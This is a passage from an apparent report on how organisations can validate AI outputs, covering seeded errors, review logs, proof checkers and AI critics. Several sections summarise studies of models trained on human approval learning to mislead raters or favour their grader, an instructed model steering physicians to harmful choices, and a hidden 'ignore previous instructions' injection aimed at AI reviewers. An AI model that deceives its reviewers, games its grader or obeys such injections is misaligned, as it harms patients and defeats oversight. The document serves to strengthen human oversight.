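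In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. Because they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, they would have seen about 19 of the 30 recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. In the second experiment, about 21 recovered in each group. The physicians still rated a useless treatment at 68 for the "highly sensitive" group, close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. They may have paid too little attention to the untreated patients, who recovered just as often.

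Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a system can be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar. That excuses some of the trust in the labels, but not the high ratings in the second experiment. Nobody had told the physicians that the AI was experimental, and the researchers recruited participants online, who reported their own profession. Sixty patients are also too few to rule out a moderate difference between the groups.

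A program should therefore tally the outcomes. For a treatment, it should show how many patients recovered with and without it in each group the AI has defined. A physician who had seen "70% with treatment, 70% without" would have been much more likely to notice that the drug did nothing.

### Missing outcomes

A program can count only the outcomes that somebody records. Often people record an outcome only when the AI has raised an alarm or someone has acted on its advice.

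Suppose an AI examines 1,000 brain scans and flags 100 of them. Radiologists read those 100 and find 60 bleeds. Nobody reads the other 900 scans, which contain another 20 bleeds. The log contains 40 false alarms and no missed bleeds, although the AI missed a quarter of the 80 bleeds. If radiologists also read a random 90 of the 900, they would typically find two bleeds, which suggests about 20 in the 900. They would find none about one time in eight, so the sampling has to continue from month to month.

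Sampling is harder when the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. To learn more about such applicants, it could lend to a small random share of those just below its threshold and accept any losses. But a hospital could not withhold a treatment that doctors believe is necessary just to test a prediction.

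Acting on a correct prediction can make it look wrong. If an AI warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the log may record a false alarm. An AI retrained on that log would learn to stop warning about the patients whom warnings help most. In such cases, a clinician should judge whether the evidence at the time justified the warning, and the log should note how staff responded.

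### Changes in the model or the world

A track record applies to the version of the AI that produced it and the cases that version handled. Doctronic's physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals to a human to be overly cautious, and Fierce Healthcare quotes one of the company's founders saying it can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the tuned version may also approve more renewals that it shouldn't, and the 91% agreement rate was measured on the earlier version.

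TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that once an organisation has accepted an AI, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original version faced. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires every party to sign any amendment to the company's approved plan. Organisations that buy AI can ask for a similar term that includes notice of every new version.

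After an update, staff can run the new version on old cases with known answers. This quickly reveals many new faults, but the developer may have used similar cases to improve the model. Good results therefore justify starting the next round of checking, perhaps with a shorter first stage, but not carrying over the previous version's record in full.

The cases an AI handles can also change without any update to the AI, and its lifetime average error rate is slow to reflect the effect. Suppose an AI has made 30 errors in 3,000 checks, and its error rate then triples to 3%. After another 200 checks, its lifetime average will have risen only from 1% to about 1.1%.

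The statistician E. S. Page published a better method, the cumulative sum chart, in 1954. It can use the same scoring as the sequential test: add 54 for an error and subtract 1 for a correct output. But the score never goes below 0, so years of good results cannot push it so low that new errors go unnoticed. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 145.

If the error rate stays at 1%, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 2,700 checks. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm comes after about 190 checks on average. In the example of 1,000 prescriptions a month with a 10% sample, those checks would take almost two months, and patients would receive nearly 60 wrong prescriptions in that time. Checking a larger share would shorten the delay in proportion.

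### When approvals become training data

The record can also become unreliable if the developer trains the AI on reviewers' approvals, because this rewards any errors the reviewers missed.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and had people with limited time judge the models' answers. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, although nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems.

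Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. The study shows that this kind of training can make a model favour its grader, but it does not show how often finished products do so after safety training.

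Mitchell and colleagues say the human rater could be an "exploitable part of the reward channel". They add that an agent that can predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its failures to those areas. They would accept training on approvals only if developers audit those approvals against an independent measure of how well people are checking.

Without such an audit, the recorded error rate can fall while safety gets worse. Suppose an AI's error rate stays at 2%, but it learns to make its errors less obvious, and the reviewers' catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. The recorded error rate drops from 1.4% to 1%, which looks like progress, but the share of outputs with errors that reviewers miss rises from 0.6% to 1%.

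The organisation should keep some cases out of training and use only those to measure the AI's track record. It should establish the correct answers for these cases by a more thorough method than ordinary review, such as a laboratory test or an expert with plenty of time. If reviewers approve more of the AI's outputs on ordinary cases but its accuracy on the reserved cases does not rise, the AI has probably become more persuasive.

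### When a record justifies trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it can be trusted only when the situation contains reliable clues to what will happen and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An expert's confidence is not evidence that either condition has been met.

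Weather forecasters get frequent, independent checks on their predictions. A forecaster who predicts the chance of rain twice a day collects more than 700 results a year, usually within a day of each forecast. The rain gauge reading doesn't depend on the forecast, and the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. Studies in the 1970s found that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time.

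Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who soon see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who get little information about the diagnoses they miss. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues got frequent and immediate feedback. But a single recovery was weak evidence that the treatment worked, since patients could also recover without it, and nobody added up the results for the physicians. Weather forecasters, by contrast, state a probability in advance and receive a score.

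The invoice-reading AI is in a similar position to the weather forecaster because it handles many similar cases and a clerk can establish the right total within minutes. But when an AI predicts which job applicants will still be good employees in five years, the first results will arrive after the company has replaced the model several times, and only for the applicants the company hired.

Sometimes an organisation can shorten the wait by having the AI predict something that happens sooner, such as an employee's assessment after three months. It can then find out within a year whether the AI predicts those assessments well. It still has to use data on past employees to check whether three-month assessments are a good guide to how employees do over the next five years.

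## Testing whether the validation works

An AI's track record shows how often it is right, but not how many of its errors reviewers stop. An organisation needs to test that separately, even when its reviewers are qualified and have enough time and a well-designed screen.

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, present a framework for validating AI agents in drug development that treats human review as a safeguard to test like any other. An organisation first rates the risk of a use as if nobody reviewed the outputs, then tests whether review lowers it. This includes testing whether an error made early in an agent's run is still visible when the reviewer sees the work. Burugupalli and colleagues apply the framework to four uses, including choosing sites for a clinical trial, but don't measure how many errors reviewers catch in any of them.

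Measurements of whether human validation works are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI in investigations that use public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible practice. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test in which ten experts accepted fake threat reports as often as real ones.

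Neither reviewers' confidence nor their sign-off shows that validation works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed them. Tan (2026) points out in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a record that a person accepted an output does not establish that the output was correct.

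### Comparing four conditions

The most informative test compares four conditions on the same past cases, whose right answers the organisation already knows. Suppose an insurer tests its review on 200 old claims, and the AI gets 20 of them wrong.

| Condition | Claims | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| Person alone | 200 | 170 (85%) |
| Person and AI together | 200 | 184 (92%) |
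| Person and AI together, when the AI is wrong | 20 | 8 (40%) |

In the first three rows, the reviewers and the AI together did better than either alone, which suggests that the review works. But reviewers corrected only eight of the AI's 20 errors and changed four of its correct decisions to wrong ones.

The insurer should also look at how people working alone did on those 20 claims. If they got 14 right, the AI's answer misled reviewers on at least six claims that people can normally judge, and hiding the answer at first might help. If they got only eight right, the claims were simply hard, and reviewers need better evidence or more skill.

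Studies that leave out some of the conditions are hard to interpret. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* describes a comparison covering 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 87.3% of cancers without an older kind of detection software and 85.3% with it. This is good evidence that the software didn't help, but we can't tell from it whether the software marked the wrong places or radiologists ignored it when it was right.

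The insurer should assign reviewers to conditions at random, and nobody should judge the same claim twice, because they may remember it. The people who score the decisions should not know which condition produced them. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts scored 280 runs of AI-assisted research this way. A researcher's decision to stop a flawed project counted as a success, although it produced nothing to publish. The insurer should likewise give reviewers credit for stopping a wrong decision they cannot correct, and mark them down for stopping a right one.

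### Seeding known errors

Twenty AI errors are too few to measure the correction rate precisely. If reviewers correct eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Organisations can collect more evidence during normal work by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real outputs.

If reviewers catch 35 of 50 seeded errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If the AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 outputs, reviewers would miss somewhere between 38 and 88 of them. Catching 140 of 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to between 63% and 76%. With only 50 seeded errors per test, a drop from 35 caught to 30 could easily be due to chance.

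A seeded error must never take effect. The system should block it even if the reviewer approves it, reveal it to the reviewer straight after the decision, and keep it out of the AI's track record and training data.

### What airports have learned

Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed using it with radar operators and factory inspectors in 1964. American airports began using it in 2000, and officials hoped it would make baggage screeners more diligent, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

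In threat image projection, a program adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the program added it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues tested whether screeners' scores on projected threats predict how well they detect real ones. They analysed 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85% of the items. But screeners caught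 a larger share of projected threats than of real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

Seeding can also improve detection by making errors seem less rare, which counteracts the rare-target effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one of their four experiments, adding targets raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Detection improved even without feedback, though students who received feedback did better overall.

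The benefit did not spread to other kinds of target. When students searched for both T and O but all the added targets were of one kind, they got no better at finding the other. So a company that seeds only wrong totals should not expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing contract clauses.

Finding letters is much simpler than searching a bag or checking a report. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted projected threats detected more than airports that had not. But American performance data are secret, so outsiders cannot check how large the benefit is today. The evidence that seeding measures detection is stronger than the evidence that it improves detection.

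### Tests that are too easy

Reviewers may catch a seeded error because it looks like a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 professional screeners examine test images from an airport in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). About one in six images looked artificial, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the items around it. These flaws raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point.

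Placing threats in nearly empty bags or on trays of loose items caused a much larger distortion. Without these easy images, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. People who design seeded errors should therefore care more about making them as hard to find as real ones than about making them look perfectly natural.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how hard it is to plant good errors. Its first 100, planted in ten research papers, were so basic that AI reviewers found them straight away. Making good ones also required deleting text, such as the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used realistic errors in short financial reports, such as a figure from the wrong quarter, another company's figure or two swapped digits. It tested an AI reviewer,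 so it shows how to build such a test but not how people would do on it. Its lookup tool also failed for three companies because of a hidden character in their names, and 23 trials had to be rerun. Someone should test every seeded error before the review to make sure reviewers could find it.

The best source of test errors is the organisation's own past errors, which are realistic because they really happened. They still lean towards the easier ones, because somebody eventually noticed them. Test errors also become less useful with reuse, since reviewers may come to recognise them. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, detection of projected threats rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had learned the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the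 average score approaches 90%.

### Testing the whole chain

Human reviewers can catch flaws only in the work that reaches them. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that AI companies plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, across all the work of their AI agents. The companies would then count how many flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

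Suppose a company seeds 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, and people review 40 of those and recognise 30. The reviewers caught 75% of the flaws they reviewed, but the monitors and reviewers together caught only 30% of the original 100. A flaw that a monitor flags but nobody reviews should count as missed, because nobody acts on it. This matters at Anthropic, where monitors flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week and people review about 50, after AI has filtered and summarised the rest.

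Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's AI monitors in this way. They found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. American clinical laboratories, by contrast, face sanctions if they don't process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. Pistillo and colleagues caution that even good tests probably overstate how much reviewers detect, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

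### Estimating what everyone missed

Two separate reviews of the same outputs make it possible to estimate how many errors neither reviewer found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60%. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all errors, the 24 are 60% of the total, which must be 40:

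30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the reviewers found 36 different errors (30 + 24 − 18), so they probably missed four. With such small numbers, chance alone makes the estimated total of 40 uncertain by about five in either direction, though the true total cannot be lower than 36.

The method assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the rest. In practice, both tend to find the obvious ones. This increases the overlap between their lists, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are and the estimate of missed errors too low. Suppose the outputs contain 20 more errors that neither reviewer could see, because both worked from an AI summary that left out the relevant facts. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be four missed errors, although the true number would be 24.

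Other problems make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on wording, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss very little. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If six of the first reviewer's 30 findings turn out not to be errors, and the second reviewer reported none of those six, the estimated total falls from 40 to 32 (24 × 24 ÷ 18). An expert should therefore confirm each finding before anyone calculates the total.

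Using an AI as the second reviewer is inexpensive, but there is mixed evidence on whether its misses would be independent of the first reviewer's. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* found that different models caught surprisingly different planted errors, but warned that all of them together might still miss whole categories of error. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their mistakes were strongly correlated, especially among the more accurate models. If the AI that checks a text resembles the AI that wrote it, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

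### Reading the logs

Logging takes much less work than testing and covers every review. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend recording overrides, edits, rejected and abandoned outputs, and cases that reviewers pass to someone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) would add defects discovered later, along with their severity, how long they went unnoticed and what kind of review the output had received. These late discoveries are particularly useful because the rest of the log contains no direct evidence of what reviewers missed.

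The approval rate is the easiest figure to calculate and the easiest to misread, as this invented comparison shows.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Good AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 100 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 99 | 95 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Errors approved | 10 | 400 |

A manager who saw only the approval rates could not tell these teams apart, although one lets through 40 times as many errors. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests was just as ambiguous until Anthropic planted dangerous commands. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, suggests that an override rate below 5% may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would override only 1% of outputs if only 1% were wrong. The guide also suggests comparing the rate with that of the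 first weeks of use, which is a better test as long as neither the AI nor the cases it handles have changed.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. If an expert needs 40 seconds to open the source document and find the right figure, an approval after five seconds cannot have included that check. An average can hide such rushed approvals, because a reviewer who spends five seconds on half the items and 175 seconds on the rest averages 90 seconds, which looks adequate.

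The reasons reviewers give for overrides show what they are looking for. If nearly all the reasons concern wording, reviewers may be editing the text without checking its facts. If the same error keeps recurring, a program might be able to detect it.

Managers should also compare results from different parts of a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which screeners' detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Suppose reviewers caught 20 of 25 seeded errors in the first hour and 15 of 25 later, making up the total of 35 out of 50. The fall from 80% to 60% is worth following up, but it could be chance.

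For live monitoring, the log has to cover the whole period until someone stops the harm. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. A log that ended when the review began would have made the response look much faster than it was.

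### The objection that measurement becomes surveillance

Reviewers may reasonably object to software that times every decision and plants errors in their work to test them. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. Staff who are afraid of missing a planted error can easily protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly unusual, which harms customers or patients.

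The statistics support part of this objection. In one analysis by Buser and colleagues, 50 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of only 0.43, so more than half of the variation between people's scores was noise. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone, and reaching that took 214 threats on average. A reviewer who checks 60 outputs a day, 2% of them seeded, would need about 178 working days to see that many, so a ranking of individuals based on a few months of results would mostly reflect luck.

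An organisation can avoid most of this by telling staff that seeded errors exist, scoring needless rejections as well as misses, and reporting results for the team. It should agree with staff beforehand who can see individual records and when to delete them. Testing can benefit reviewers too. Becker and colleagues mention that baggage screeners found their work more engaging with projected threats. A catch rate that falls when the queue grows is also good evidence for employing more people. A determined manager could still misuse the records. But without any measurement, the organisation may blame a reviewer for an error that hardly anyone in that job would have caught.

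### What to do with a failing result

The organisation should decide what counts as failure before it sees the result. The hospital in the earlier example assumed that its pharmacists catch 60% of wrong medication changes. If they catch only 15 of 50 seeded errors, or 30%, with an interval of 19% to 44%, the result is too low to blame on chance. With two or three wrong proposals a week, an average of 1.75 would reach patients, instead of the one the hospital had planned for.

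If the pharmacists missed most of the errors late in long sessions or in very short checks, the hospital should give each of them fewer proposals to check or have the AI make fewer. If they missed errors even with plenty of time, it should change the task, for example by displaying the test result they needed.

If the missed errors have something in common, an automated check may catch them. Suppose 20 of the 35 missed errors were doses above a published limit. A program that blocks such doses would raise the combined catch rate to 35 out of 50, or 70%. The hospital would then have to repeat the test with new errors, because it designed the program around the old ones.

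If none of this works, the hospital should stop relying on the review and assess the AI as if nobody checked its proposals. Tan argues that when the evidence for accepting an AI's output is insufficient, the options are to reject it, switch to a fallback chosen in advance or refer it to someone with the authority to decide. The hospital's fallback could be to have doctors propose medication changes themselves, as they did before the AI.

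A failing result also casts doubt on outputs that people have already approved. If the hospital last passed the test 13 weeks ago and the catch rate fell soon afterwards, about 23 wrong medication changes may have reached patients since then. Pharmacists should recheck approved changes to the most dangerous drugs first.

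## Validating outputs that reviewers cannot judge unaided

Testing reviewers with seeded errors or old cases works only if somebody knows the right answers. AI systems now also produce work that nobody in the organisation could easily have done, such as a summary of thousands of pages or a proof of an open mathematical problem. Reviewers need help to judge such work, and much of that help comes from other AI systems.

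### Checking an answer without redoing the work

A facial recognition system gives a police officer a match score, and the officer can decide whether the match makes sense given everything else known about the case without checking the system's calculation. A general-purpose AI that summarises the evidence does analysis the officer would otherwise do. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that relying on human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many tasks like this.

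To find an error in the summary, they reason, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the evidence, and an officer who has done that no longer needs the AI's summary. Police forces adopt the AI to save time, but on this argument it saves time only to the extent that officers skip the check.

The main reply is that many answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes less than a minute. If an AI flags two of 500 burglary reports as mentioning the same van, an officer only has to read those two to check. But if it concludes that no two burglaries are connected, the officer would have to read all 500 reports to be sure.

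Suppose a detective needs ten hours to read 40 witness statements and two more to write a summary. If an AI writes the summary and links each of its 50 sentences to a source, the detective can check each sentence against its source in two minutes and save about ten hours in total. This check will find invented or distorted facts. To find facts that the AI left out, the detective has to read the statements, and then the AI saves only the two hours of writing.

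Reading four randomly chosen statements in full would take an hour. If the AI left something important out of four of the 40, there is only about a one in three chance that the sample includes any of them. Over 50 cases, however, checking four statements per case would give a fairly good estimate of how often the AI leaves things out.

Relins and Birks also point out that a summary can mislead even if nothing in it is wrong, for example by giving too much weight to one piece of evidence. Their argument is convincing for open-ended assessments, such as how much danger a family is in, where reviewers can settle very little by following links to sources. But "incoherent" is too strong for work that consists mainly of separate claims with sources.

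A police force can't avoid the problem by checking only the summaries that seem important, because a summary of a minor incident may look routine until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. Relins and Birks recommend that forces use purpose-built tools where possible and pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are adequate ways to test it on police work. A force could do some of this testing safely by having the AI summarise closed cases that detectives already know well. It would also need to compare detectives' summaries with one another, because two good summaries of the same evidence can differ.

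### When the AI steers its reviewer

Reviewers who know the subject well can still fail if the AI leads them away from the right answer. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 physicians from 42 countries. They all worked in neurocritical care (intensive care for brain injuries and diseases) and made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on cases from that field.

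Each physician consulted the same AI model under two conditions without knowing it. In one condition, the researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards options that experts had agreed were correct, and in the other, towards options that experts had agreed were harmful.

| | Aligned model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions at targeted points | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions at targeted points | 83% | 25% |
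| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

The experiment compared a harmful adviser with a helpful one, so part of the gap comes from the loss of good advice. It doesn't show how well these physicians would have done alone. The researchers also told the model to steer the physicians, so the result doesn't show how often AI systems do this without instructions. But it does show how much harm could follow if an attacker altered a medical AI's instructions, or if training on reviewers' approvals made a model persuasive instead of accurate.

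The physicians had the expertise to recognise a bad option and the authority to reject it, but Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and authority alone cannot make conversational AI safe in medicine. The hospital also needs a check outside the conversation. For example, a second physician could assess the patient's data and the planned treatment without seeing anything the AI wrote. The hospital could also test each new version of the AI for steering, although a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use.

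### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an automatic check can replace most of a human referee's work. Mathematicians build on one another's results, but none can personally verify everything they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and explains how Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, helps remove it.

To use Lean, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted axioms and earlier steps. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, users can also export a proof and check it independently. Who wrote the proof and how convincing it sounds don't affect the kernel's check, so an AI cannot get a faulty argument past it by writing well.

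The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, a person still has to read that statement and decide whether it is the intended theorem. For example, the twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. This can be written as "for every number n, there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime". Omitting "larger than n" makes the statement trivial, because p = 3 works for every n. Lean would accept a proof of that trivial statement, but the conjecture would still be open.

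The reviewer also has to read the definitions that the statement uses, since a wrong definition can make a theorem trivial too. The proof may contain shortcuts as well. Lean lets an author leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", and anything that relies on that proof then depends on an unproved claim. An author can also add new axioms, or use commands that rely on more software than the kernel. noze found none of these shortcuts in the main files of the ten results it examined. A program can search for them, so the reviewer can spend most of their time on what the statement means.

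When a program checks a formal proof, a person needs to check only the statement and its definitions, which might fill two pages when the proof fills 200. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom does this. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, the AI translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate program checks each step. Mathematicians then write an explanation for publication. Because the AI also does the translation, the formal statement could contain its misunderstanding of the problem. To guard against this, a mathematician could write a second version of the statement without seeing the AI's and have Lean check a proof that the two are equivalent.

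OpenAI tested the limits of human refereeing on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

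The error was in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch, mostly to repair proofs or clarify and correct statements. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts (2.4%). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors, so the final figure may be higher. A proof checker catches slips such as a wrong sign, which a tired referee can overlook. The roughly 400 manuscripts without proof code still depend on referees, who should start with those that other manuscripts build on.

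Few other fields have anything as reliable as a proof checker. Programmers can run tests, but Relins and Birks cite research in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of checking AI-generated research, with proof checkers at the top, followed by tests and physical experiments, and with human judgement and another model's opinion near the bottom.

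Ding and colleagues also examined 24 systems that carry out research, most of them in computing. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the logs or random settings that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Buyers should ask for these records, because even an expert can't check an experiment without knowing what the AI did.

### AI critics

Where no automatic check exists, another AI can act as a critic by listing possible faults in the output for the reviewer to check. This helps because confirming a specific fault usually takes less time than finding it, but critics also report faults that aren't there. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT in 2024 to find errors in AI-written code. It did better than individual reviewers, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) reports that people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone.

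Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied what a critic should show people. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and asked paid raters whether each was accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its work. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

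| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no AI |

Raters who saw the AI's full analysis relied on it too much, and their worse judgments on sentences the AI got wrong cancelled out most of the benefit. Only those who saw the search results and evidence without the AI's conclusions did clearly better overall. A critic for human reviewers should therefore point to the passage that needs checking and let them reach their own conclusion.

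By a later round, the same pool of raters had improved, with unaided accuracy on all the sentences rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing them the full analysis with the AI's confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that gives its reviewers an AI critic should therefore repeat the comparison with unaided work every few months.

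A critic is least useful when it has the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the output. Choosing a critic from a different developer only partly solves this. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* describes a test of how well AI agents apply company policies. When models from two developers both failed a task, they made at least one identical error 71% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. Toloka ran the test itself, and the test covers only one kind of work.

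Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and the critic shares the misunderstanding behind 40 of them. The critic finds none of those 40, but finds 54 of the other 60. A reviewer who checks only the critic's list will catch at most 54 errors. If the reviewer also searches independently and finds half of what the critic missed, the maximum rises to 77. The reviewer should search before seeing the critic's list, because a long list of faults can make the rest of the work look thoroughly checked.

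An author can also manipulate a critic. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a scientific paper with a figure containing a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favourably. The letters were tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a human reader would hardly notice them. Organisations should therefore have a program check each document for hidden text before a critic reads it.

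### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Reviewers who can't judge a whole market analysis may still be able to judge each figure, calculation and quotation in it. The AI in the study by Jain and colleagues worked this way, dividing each sentence into separate factual claims before it looked for evidence.

There is little evidence that splitting alone helps people catch errors. In that study, raters who saw the list of claims also saw the AI's reasoning about them, so the effect of the list can't be separated from the harm done by the reasoning. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built around a list of requirements didn't increase the share of errors people caught either.

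The method also requires each part to be very accurate. If an analysis has 20 independent parts and each is right 99% of the time, the whole analysis will be free of errors only 82% of the time.

If an AI decides how to split the work, reviewers will probably overlook whatever it leaves out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use a web-browsing agent to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. Five of ten attempts gave wrong results, mostly because the agent didn't scroll down to the section on appetisers. Someone could have checked each recipe on the agent's list and found nothing wrong. A person who knows the task should therefore list its parts before seeing the output, and add a completeness check, such as comparing the result with the site's own index.

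### Combining human and AI ratings

A confidence threshold can also be used to choose between the AI's rating and people's ratings for each output. Jain and colleagues used the AI's rating when it was more than 62% confident and a majority vote of about five people for the other 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. When the raters could also see the AI's evidence, the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time.

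| Method | Accuracy | Errors in 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 372 |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 236 |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 205 |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 167 |

People improved the results here even though they were less accurate than the AI overall, because under the rule they judged only the cases on which they did better. But this took a lot of time. Raters who saw the evidence completed about 15 ratings an hour, so the five ratings for each sentence took about 20 minutes. Each error removed required roughly 80 minutes of human work.

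Based on the published figures, about 125 of the 167 remaining errors were in the 1,638 sentences that the AI had rated with high confidence and no person had looked at, so this method also needs random checks.

Human raters also set the answers that counted as correct, although Jain and colleagues chose more skilled people for this. If those people made the same mistake as the AI, the AI's rating would have counted as correct, so the real number of shared errors may be higher than reported.

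### Debate between models

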